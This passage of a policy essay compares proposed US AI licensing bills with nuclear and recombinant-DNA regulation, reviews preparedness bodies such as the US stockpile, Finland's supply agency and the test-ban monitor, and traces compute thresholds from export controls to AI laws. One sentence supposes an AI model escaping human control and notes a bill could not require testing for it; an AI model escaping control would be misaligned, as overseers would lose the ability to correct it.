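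The framework that senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 resembles the nuclear regime most closely. Companies would need a license from an independent body to develop the most capable general-purpose models, or models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. They would have to manage risks, test models before release and report serious incidents, and the body could audit applicants, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Oversight of AI*. The framework set no standard for how safe a model had to be.

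Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed a narrower system in December 2024, in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and hacking. A developer would run a government-designed evaluation and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could then start a review of up to 90 days and ban the model's release if its risks were "insufficiently mitigated". The office would compare what someone could do with the model to what they could do without it. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could go to prison for up to ten years.

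This bill is closer to nuclear licensing than to NIH's guidelines because it would be a statute with a veto and criminal penalties. It could also become outdated in a similar way. The office could require evaluations only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it could not make developers test whether a model might escape human control. The commerce secretary would recommend changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, but Congress would have to adopt them, whereas NIH could revise its guidelines itself.

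Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has more in common with the early oversight of recombinant DNA. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) gives the bill's threshold, also 10^26 operations, and describes a system of government clearance. The bill's text is weaker. It would bar developers from releasing a model unless they took part in Energy Department tests and handed over the information the department requested, but it sets no score that a model must reach. A developer could apparently release a model that failed every test. The fine for not taking part would be at least $1 million a day.

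The program would be meant to learn enough to recommend permanent rules, which the department would update every year. The rules could then change as the evidence did, which is also a strength of the NIH system. But the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If it began in 2027, it would expire in 2034, before a late arrival of transformative AI.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working in September 2026 on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still arguing about who would test the models. That month a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that the government,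 not AI companies, should set binding standards. The proposal resembles Romney's bill more than either historical regime, because developers might be able to proceed without permission unless the government intervened. Much would depend on whether officials had to prove that a model was dangerous or the developer had to prove that it was safe.

The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest regime, a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Wilkins writes that the bill is gaining support after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections (*Democrats Considering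 Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). The department could adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changed, so its threshold would be less likely to go out of date than Romney's.

The proposed AI pause resembles the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, but that one was voluntary, covered only some experiments and ended after about seven months. The AI pause would last until a department that does not yet exist had written its rules. The president gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which already had a large expert staff, eighteen months just to revise its existing rules. After the pause, AI developers would need approval in two stages, similar to the NRC's old construction permits and operating licenses. Like nuclear plant builders, they could be refused after spending most of the money.

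| Proposal | Who would apply, and for what | Test | Closer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, 2023 | Developers of the most capable or sensitive models, for a license | Risk management, testing and incident reporting; no stated safety level | Nuclear power |
| Romney's bill, 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; they notify an office that can ban release | Added risk from weapons or cyberattacks | Nuclear power |
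| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, for government testing | Taking part; no pass mark | Recombinant DNA |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models; procedure undecided | "Unsafe", not yet defined in public | Neither yet |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Developers of advanced AI, before development and again before release | Rules that a new department would write | A pause like that of 1974, then nuclear power |

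### Would licensing protect the largest developers?

Opponents of licensing argue that it would keep small companies out. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended licensing to the Senate in May 2023, critics suspected that he wanted to hold back competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If an application costs $20 million, that is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Large companies can also lend experts to the officials who design the tests, and can keep selling their existing products during a review. A start-up whose only model stays competitive for nine months would lose a third of that time to a 90-day review.

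Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to companies that are already large. Training a model with 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent. A company that can pay this can probably afford an application. A House draft from June 2026 explicitly exempts smaller companies by limiting its binding requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

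The reply is convincing for now, but a long wait would weaken it. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the same training run would cost about $110,000 after twenty years, and a threshold that once covered a few giant companies would cover thousands of small ones. A revenue limit would avoid this problem, but a small company might by then be able to build a dangerous model without applying for approval.

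The two older regimes only partly support the opponents' case. NuScale's $500 million shows how much a newcomer may have to spend before it sells anything. But nuclear regulation did not make the established manufacturers rich, and Westinghouse, which designed the Vogtle reactors, went bankrupt in 2017 while building them. In genetic engineering, small companies did very well. Genentech was founded in 1976, the year NIH issued its guidelines, and human insulin made with its methods was on the market six years later. The guidelines did not formally bind companies, and NIH relaxed them quickly, so this success is better evidence about light, flexible oversight than about licensing.

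Not all of the largest AI developers seem to want a strict regime either. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the report is accurate, the draft looks more like an attempt to limit the regulator's power than to keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter's idea of corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules, may therefore describe the danger better than Stigler's theory, at least while Congress is still writing the law.

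## Preparedness bodies that were tested or proved useful while waiting

Most institutions that prepare for rare disasters never face one, so nobody learns whether they would have worked. A few have been tested, including the US government's emergency medical stockpile, which was used in two pandemics and worked much better in the first. Finland and Sweden both built large reserves during the Cold War, but only Finland kept them. The organization that monitors for nuclear tests has been waiting since 1996 for its treaty to take effect, but it already does most of the work the treaty would assign it.

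### The American stockpile in two pandemics

In 1998 Congress voted $51 million for a reserve of vaccines and medicines for use after a biological or chemical attack. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, a new law named it the Strategic National Stockpile and widened its purpose to any "public health emergency". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023), the stockpile then moved from the health department to the new Department of Homeland Security, back in 2004, and to a different office of the health department in 2018. ASPR's *Stockpile Responses*, a history by the office that now runs the stockpile, reports that it has helped in more than 65 emergencies, including floods and hurricanes.

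The stockpile's first large test came in 2009, when a new strain of influenza, H1N1, spread around the world. It sent out 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out about 95% of airborne particles. Greg Burel, who directed the stockpile from 2007 to 2020, said that protective equipment was in place before much of the disease's spread (Taddonio, 2020, *Depleted National Stockpile Contributed to COVID PPE Shortage*).

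The stockpile used up its masks in passing that test. Congress had paid for them with emergency money, and the government did not replace most of them after the pandemic faded. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reports that manufacturers and state health officials asked the government to restock. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought the country would need in a severe pandemic.

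GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit for Congress, gives the stock just before the pandemic and the 90-day goals that officials set during it. The table's fourth column shows the stock divided by the goal, assuming steady use.

| Item | Stock in December 2019 | Goal for 90 days | Time the 2019 stock would have lasted | Stock in February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 300 million | 4 days | 626 million |
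| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 400 million | 7 days | 412 million |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 million | 265 million | less than 2 days | 79 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.5 billion | 8 hours | 4.3 billion |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 168,000 | reusable | 158,000 |

Another 85 million respirators would have extended a four-day supply to about a month. That might have covered much of the time factories needed to increase production, though it would not have supplied hospitals for the whole pandemic.

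Burel blames a lack of funding and refers questions about it to Congress. The investigative newsroom ProPublica found some support for this. The Obama administration requested $655 million for the stockpile for fiscal year 2012 and got $534 million. If Congress had kept funding at the 2010 level, the stockpile would have received $321 million more by the end of Obama's presidency. But the White House soon began requesting less, and GAO found that in most years from 2009 Congress gave at least what the president requested.

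The missing masks were also cheap. If a respirator cost $1 and lasted five years, keeping 85 million in stock would have cost $17 million a year plus storage, or about 3% of the stockpile's budget. The managers could have afforded that by buying less of something else, so their priorities mattered at least as much as the size of the budget.

They put masks low on the list because hospitals buy masks all the time, whereas a company that makes a smallpox drug may have no customer except the government and may stop making it if the government stops buying. Officials after 2009 therefore preferred developing new kinds of masks to restocking N95s, and expected to buy ordinary ones quickly in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year*. In 2020, countries around the world tried to do that at once. An AI institute could make the same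 mistake by planning to hire experts and rent computers after an accident, when AI companies and other governments would be bidding for them too.

### Anthrax vaccine and the charge of capture

The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021), based on more than 40,000 pages of documents and over 60 interviews, found that anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, took more than 40% of the stockpile's budget from 2010 through 2018. The budget averaged $560 million a year, so the vaccine took at least $2 billion. GAO's figures, which cover different years and include some money from outside the stockpile's budget, show a similar pattern. Between 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief funds, about three quarters of purchase spending went to products against anthrax and smallpox, while 0.1%, or about $6 million,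 went to protective equipment.

The government's target of 75 million doses came from an informal estimate. Kenneth Bernard, a biodefense adviser to President George W. Bush, told the Times that after the 2001 attacks a group of officials couldn't imagine terrorists striking more than three cities at once. They put the population of three large cities at 25 million and allowed three doses per person. They meant the figure as a starting point to be revised later, but it remained the target for more than a decade.

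Meanwhile, the evidence for such a large purchase got weaker. Analysts working for the government estimated in 2007 that prompt antibiotics would prevent more than 80% of serious illness after a large outdoor attack, and that adding the vaccine would prevent only another 4%. A federal review in 2010 advised spending less on any single threat and more on supplies with many uses, such as ventilators and reusable masks. In 2015 the stockpile's own managers recommended buying less anthrax vaccine. That year the government also approved a plan to buy tens of millions of N95s, but it repeatedly funded other priorities instead.

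Emergent spent more than $4 million on lobbying in 2015. According to two former officials, the government then raised its vaccine order by $100 million after the company said it needed the sales to stay in business. The stockpile already had enough vaccine for more than 10 million people.

Emergent replied that the country should prepare for every serious threat, that its factory had needed large investments, and that manufacturers would lose the ability to make such vaccines without a guaranteed buyer. The stockpile's officials similarly told GAO that anthrax and smallpox had been priorities for years and that, unlike many other threats, both had approved products. Those products expire, the anthrax vaccine after four years, so the stockpile has to keep buying them to maintain its supply. The anthrax vaccine also had only one seller, which left the government little power over its price.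 That price rose from about $3.35 a dose in 1998 to about $30.

The case against Emergent meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture fairly well. Government experts repeatedly described what would serve the public better, but the purchases continued, and the company worked hard to keep them going. This pattern lasted many years, while the best-known charge against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concerns one decision about one reactor.

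The case is weakest on causation. Officials had an honest reason to keep the only licensed manufacturer in business, although they could perhaps have paid for the factory without buying so many doses. They might also have spent any savings on other drugs against terrorism. Robert Kadlec, who took charge of preparedness in 2017, had received at least $360,000 in consulting fees from Emergent before joining the government, according to *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), by the Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. This is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears, because the large purchases began long before he arrived, and he told the Times that he would have bought more N95s and ventilators if he could have spent less on anthrax.

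Emergent probably captured decisions about one product. The capture was weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense, because the stockpile was still worth having. The government even used its smallpox purchases in 2022, sending out vaccine during the mpox outbreak.

Funding for anthrax defenses lasted almost two decades after the letters that killed five people, while homeowners in Gallagher's study lost their extra interest in flood insurance within nine years of a flood. The difference may be that Emergent had a strong financial reason to keep reminding Congress of the threat, unlike companies that regularly sold masks to hospitals. Fear of a rare danger can last through a long wait if someone profits from it, but the money then tends to go to their product.

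Fixed habits added to the problem. The law required the health department to review the stockpile every year, but the department skipped the 2017, 2018 and 2019 reviews. Officials told GAO that nobody was responsible for completing them during a reorganization. The missed reviews did not cause the shortage of early 2020, because each review guides purchases about three years later. But apart from additions for COVID-19, most of the recommended products and quantities were the same in 2021 as in 2015. Officials said they kept the list stable so that manufacturers could plan.

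A contract for standby capacity is worth little if nobody has tested that capacity. From May 2020, the government also paid Emergent about $27 million a month to keep production lines ready for COVID-19 vaccines, though the plant had never run at full capacity. Inspectors warned of mold, poor disinfection and inadequate training, and the plant contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Emergent told regulators that the sudden increase in production had strained the facility.

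After the shortage, the government spent $6.1 billion of relief money on COVID-19 supplies for the stockpile. The stockpile then held about 158,000 ventilators that needed servicing once or twice a year, and hundreds of millions of masks with expiry dates. Stockpile officials said they had no legal power to sell masks to hospitals before the masks expired. Without that power or a larger regular budget, the stockpile could run out of masks again, as it did after 2009.

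### Finland and Sweden

During the Cold War, Sweden kept emergency stock from expiring by regularly selling and replacing it. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Securing Scandinavia*, one depot held 330 tonnes of coffee. Its managers replaced the coffee every six months and sold the old stock to cafés and supermarkets. The depot was part of "total defense", a system in which companies, local authorities and ordinary citizens all had tasks in case of war. Finland had a similar system.

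After the Soviet Union collapsed, Sweden dismantled most of its own preparedness system. It stopped requiring new shelters in 2002, gave up most of its reserves and suspended conscription in 2010. Raivaaja's *Finland, ‘Prepper Nation of the Nordics,’ Isn’t Worried About Masks* reports that Norway and Denmark also almost entirely abandoned their stockpiles.

Finland kept its National Emergency Supply Agency, which stores fuel, grain, medicines and other goods. A levy on fuel and electricity brings in about €40 million a year for the agency's fund, or roughly €7 per person, and the fund has built up assets of around €2 billion. Before the pandemic, Finland also required manufacturers and importers of medicines by law to hold three to ten months' supply (Library of Congress, 2020). Developers must still put shelters in large new buildings, and many of the shelters serve as garages, sports halls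 or swimming pools in peacetime.

Sweden's shelters outlasted its preparedness planning because concrete needs little maintenance. The country still has about 64,000 shelters, with room for some 7 million people, or two thirds of the population. Finland has about 50,000, with room for 4.8 million people, or more than 85% of its population.

On March 23, 2020, Finland's health ministry decided to open the emergency stocks of medical supplies and distribute protective equipment through five hospital districts (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, *The Finnish State will ensure the sufficiency of protective equipment*, 2020). This gave hospitals equipment to use while other countries competed for deliveries and Swedish care homes ran short. But some of the masks were out of date, and Finland also had too little protective equipment, according to *Lessons from Coronavirus* by RUSI, a British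 defense research institute. The supply agency then ordered millions of euros' worth of masks through inexperienced middlemen. The first delivery did not meet hospital standards, and the agency's director resigned.

Sweden had many times more COVID-19 deaths per person than Finland in 2020, but this is weak evidence about the value of stockpiles. Sweden also had looser restrictions, and the gap in excess deaths narrowed a great deal over the following two years. The safest conclusion is that Finland's reserve gave its hospitals some extra time.

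Finland faced a different test in 2022, when Russia stopped exporting electricity and natural gas to it. Gas importers already had to hold substitute fuels, gas was a small part of Finland's energy supply, and the government quickly leased a floating terminal for liquefied gas. Prices rose sharply, but the power stayed on. Finland has since taken on work for its neighbors as well, hosting a European Union reserve of equipment for chemical, biological and nuclear accidents and practicing sending supplies from it (Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland exercises use of EU strategic stockpiles*).

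Sweden has been rebuilding. It restarted total defense planning in 2015, after Russia seized Crimea, and brought back conscription a few years later. It now plans more than 35 billion kronor, over $3 billion, of additional civil defense spending between 2025 and 2030. Money has not restored everything quickly. Two Swedish authorities concluded that the country's medicine stocks were too small for a crisis or war and listed 130 measures to fix this, according to Nordic Life Science's *Preparedness for a new era*. (The article comes from a company that stores and distributes medicines, so it has an interest in the answer, but the finding is the authorities' own.)

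Finland and Sweden differ in geography and history as well as policy. Finland has a 1,300-kilometer border with Russia and fought two wars against the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944, while Sweden has not fought a war since 1814. Most Finnish trade crosses the Baltic Sea, which an enemy could close. Finland also never stopped conscripting young men, so most families know someone who has trained for a national emergency. In *Finland is ready for the next crisis*, Ilomäki (2025) credits geography and history for the national habit of preparing, although he works for the supply agency and might be expected to credit the agency instead.

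Policy still matters under those conditions. Norway also borders Russia, but it did not keep its stockpiles. Even in Finland, some people were still laughing at emergency preparedness in 2018, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. A levy and legal duties on companies could survive such a period because nobody had to argue for them again every year. Most countries will not have Finland's memories when they think about AI, so they may need those legal arrangements even more than Finland did.

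### Thirty years without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. Five governments signed but never ratified: those of China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States. North Korea, India and Pakistan never signed at all, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*).

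The treaty's founders set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually known as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), to build the monitoring system without waiting for the missing countries. The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. By June 2025, the commission had installed 301 of the stations, and 292 of them had met its technical standards, according to CTBTO (2025).

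Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. A fourth group samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. These movements produce different mixtures of seismic waves, so analysts can usually tell them apart. Radioactive material can then show that an explosion was nuclear.

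North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all of them. Treaty signatories receive the time, place, depth and size of a suspected test within hours (CTBTO (2026)). Proving that an explosion was nuclear is harder. A station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test. Xenon from the 2013 test took 55 days to reach a station in Japan, and no station found any after the 2009 test. The network might also miss a very small or deliberately muffled explosion. The organization cannot send inspectors to settle such doubts until the treaty is in force. For now it rehearses on-site inspections, and it planned a large exercise in Namibia for 2026 (Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*).

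The network is also useful between nuclear tests. The organization began sharing its data with tsunami warning centers after a tsunami killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean in 2004. By December 2025, 23 centers in 22 countries had signed agreements to receive the data, according to CTBTO. The network's radiation stations tracked material from the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, and scientists use its recordings to study whales and monsoons. In 2025, Italy and the European Union paid for repairs at two Indonesian stations that also support the country's tsunami warnings (CTBTO (2025)).

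All this costs about $130 million a year. The signatories pay shares based on their United Nations dues. The United States has been the largest contributor even though it has not ratified the treaty, and it gets data from places where it could not easily put its own instruments.

The organization has had less influence on whether countries test nuclear weapons. They carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterward. But the United States, Russia, Britain and France had stopped by early 1996, before the network existed, so the network cannot have caused most of that decline. The network may have helped keep testing rare by making a test of any useful size very hard to hide.

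That restraint is now in doubt. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization, warned in April 2026 that one country's test could lead to others in a spiral that "may never be able to be stopped" (AM 920 The Answer's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, gave a similar warning at the end of August (The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). If testing resumes, the treaty will have failed even though the network will work as designed. The network might then lose some political support, although governments would have more reason than ever to want its data.

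### What the useful bodies shared

Finland's supply agency and the test-ban organization both provide things that outsiders need in ordinary years. Warning centers need the test-ban organization's seismic data whether or not anyone tests a bomb. Finland's agency released fuel in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina tightened the oil market, and crop seeds in 2018, after a bad growing season. Disaster relief gave American civil defense the same advantage, but it damaged the original mission more than the daily work of these two bodies does. Their daily work uses the same equipment as their original mission, so a seismic station that records earthquakes properly can also record a nuclear test.

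Both bodies could also check themselves often against real events. Analysts can tell from daily earthquakes whether the stations are working, and the Finnish agency can tell from small shortages whether it can get goods to customers. The American stockpile had many real emergencies too, but a hurricane does not show how many masks a pandemic would require. Tests also help only if someone has the money and the duty to act on the results. The 2009 pandemic was the only event that showed how many masks were needed, and it led to a great deal of advice but very little restocking.

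Steady funding may have mattered most. Finland's levy and the national contributions to the test-ban organization continue in years without a crisis. The United States bought its masks with emergency funds, and the regular budget that should have paid to replace them was still spent largely on preparing for the threats feared in 2001. Voters seem to give politicians little credit for preparedness, which makes a levy attractive, but a levy can also keep a body going after it has stopped being useful.

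These conclusions rest on four cases, none of them about AI. Each was included because a danger arrived or because the body was already known for useful work, so the sample favors successes. Other bodies may have had a levy, a daily product and regular tests and still failed with little notice. Sweden's is the only one of the four that a government largely dismantled, and Sweden differs from Finland in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any single rule.

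An AI institute could copy the test-ban organization's funding arrangements and data sharing, but it could not keep the same instruments for thirty years, because tests of AI models go out of date much faster than seismic stations do.

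## Computing-power thresholds in export control and in AI law

Laws on the most capable AI models usually apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Such a limit is easy to write and fairly easy to check. But computers get faster every year, so a fixed limit gradually covers different models. These laws are too new to show the long-term effect, but American export controls used a similar limit for fast computers from the early 1990s.

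US officials feared that China, Russia, India and other countries would use powerful computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles. A company therefore needed a license to sell these countries a computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

### From 195 to 190,000

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give the main changes.

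| Announced | License needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

(The figures from January 1996 to February 2000 are for civilian buyers. Military buyers had lower limits, starting at 2,000.)

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, which is a doubling about once a year. Near the end it rose faster still. Between August 2000 and January 2002, a period of sixteen months, it grew 6.8 times, so the doubling time was

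16 × ln 2 / ln 6.8 = 5.8 months

Officials had good reason to keep raising the limit. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1994 limit a company would have needed a license to sell an ordinary office computer to a school in Moscow.

Congress made the limit harder to change in November 1997. Under the statute (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4604*), an exporter had to notify the government before selling one of these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. Several departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a license. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit only after sending Congress a report on whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses the computers could have, and how those uses would affect national security.

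The new figure then took effect after a waiting period, which was six months until Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000. Six months was a long time in that market. In August 2000, President Clinton immediately raised the license limit to 28,000 MTOPS, but the limit for notices could not rise to match it until February 26, 2001 (Federal Register, 2000). By then he had already announced the next increase, to 85,000.

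Clinton said in January 2001 that he would prefer to end the controls because no meaningful standard existed for them. He kept them because the 1997 statute required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the statute. It was still in force in June 2017, when President Trump assigned the writing of its reports to the commerce secretary. The statute's text still gave the limit in MTOPS, a measure officials had stopped using in 2006.

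### Poorly justified increases

Congress's auditors at GAO examined four of the president's reports between 2000 and 2006 and found them all inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), on the increase in the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, is the fullest account.

That increase began with a letter from a computer industry coalition in August 2001. Industry representatives told officials that large numbers of servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which ran at almost 190,000 MTOPS, would reach the market in early 2002. The president's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten in May 2002 and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. The Commerce Department had not checked the claim with a formal study of foreign supply. Its officials first said this was because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials later said the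 department lacked the resources.

The report also said little about military uses. Energy Department experts had concluded in 2001 that computers above 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers, yet the new limit was nineteen times that level. The limit had originally been a rough measure of danger, but Defense officials told GAO that the government had set the new one based on the market and what it thought it could control.

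This looks somewhat like capture. An industry asked for a weaker rule, supplied the evidence for it and got what it wanted. But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires a shift away from the public interest, and it is less clear that this happened. In 2001, the Commerce Department received only sixteen applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. The higher limit therefore freed few sales that the government would have stopped, but it did remove the conditions that came with a license, such as rules on where the buyer had to keep the machine.

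Those conditions were already hard to enforce. More than 700 inspections of computers in China were overdue in January 2002, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. According to the official in charge, the backlog included machines that were no longer advanced enough to need a license, so inspectors still had to account for old computers after the rules had changed.

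GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports a similar problem with the next change. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and the new limit would have let companies sell 28 of them without a license. The president's report did not mention this. The Defense Department replied that a full list of military uses was impractical because computing changed so quickly. That may well have been true, but the government had not asked Congress to change the requirement.

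### Linking small computers together

The officials' best argument for higher limits was that buyers could get around the old ones by linking many small computers into a cluster that worked as one large machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) notes that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no license, when the license limit was 28,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

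Clusters were an imperfect substitute for single machines. They were harder to operate than to build, because the user had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data without a manufacturer's software. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single machine of the same nominal speed. The State Department still thought clusters had made the controls ineffective. Both departments could be partly right, since a determined buyer can evade a limit, but doing so may still require time and skilled staff.

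MTOPS was also a poor measure of what a computer could do. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had reached that conclusion in 1995, but the government kept using MTOPS for another decade. In 2002, the commerce secretary told GAO that replacing it would require a new statute. In 2006, the administration replaced it using the procedure in the existing statute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained the change. The old formula gave too much credit to ordinary processors, because it counted short, simple operations that cheap chips had become good at. It arguably gave too little credit to vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suit some military calculations better. The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic, in teraflops (trillions of operations per second).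 It multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 of these "weighted" teraflops, so a license was necessary for

- a vector computer above 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83 teraflops
- any other computer above 0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 teraflops

While preparing the change, the bureau found that the main license limit had risen many times but a limit of 500 MTOPS in a related rule had been "repeatedly overlooked". It also found that a rule for countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism still had a limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s. The bureau kept that limit and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops, the new measure.

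Later increases came less often. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit. The US president's report on the increase did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The group agreed to another increase in December 2011, and the United States adopted it in July 2012, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012).

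The export limit changed, contrary to what theories of policy drift might suggest, because an official had the power to change it and an organized industry wanted it raised. The flawed formula changed much more slowly, although some in the industry wanted to replace or drop it. At least one minor limit stayed fixed because officials had overlooked it.

### What the AI laws count

Laws on advanced AI count the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, whereas export controls measured a computer's speed. For most large language models the total is roughly

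6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just under California's threshold and well over the European Union's.

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 in about twelve days. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that developers were learning to spread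 training across several sites, which might avoid the threshold for a single data center. Buyers of small computers had evaded the export limit in much the same way. The commerce secretary could have updated the figures, but President Trump revoked the order before anyone needed to.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model poses no such risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also place a model below this limit in the same category. It must change the limit when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, although the European Parliament or the member governments can veto the change.

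California's SB 53, from September 2025, sets its computing threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. All developers above the threshold, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state.

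An earlier version of SB 53 allowed the attorney general to change the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. To win over opponents, the bill's sponsors removed that power, along with a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and raised the revenue limit from $100 million. The California Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year, but according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it can only send recommendations to the legislature.

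New York's RAISE Act originally had a second test, that the computation cost at least $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this test with California's wording. New York began registering developers in November, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must register by January 1 and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law.

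| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological models) | Report training, security and test results | Commerce secretary |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | European Commission, subject to a veto |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | Legislature |
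| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Register, publish a safety plan and report incidents | Legislature |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | Legislature |

More computing-power thresholds may follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so each state would still have to keep its own threshold up to date.

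LawAI, commenting on a draft of the report that led to SB 53, called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. It warned that a law that isn't updated may soon stop covering the systems it was written for, and it expects this to happen "by default". Export controls only partly support this warning, because their main limit did change. But the president could change that limit by writing a report, while California's legislature would have to pass a new law.

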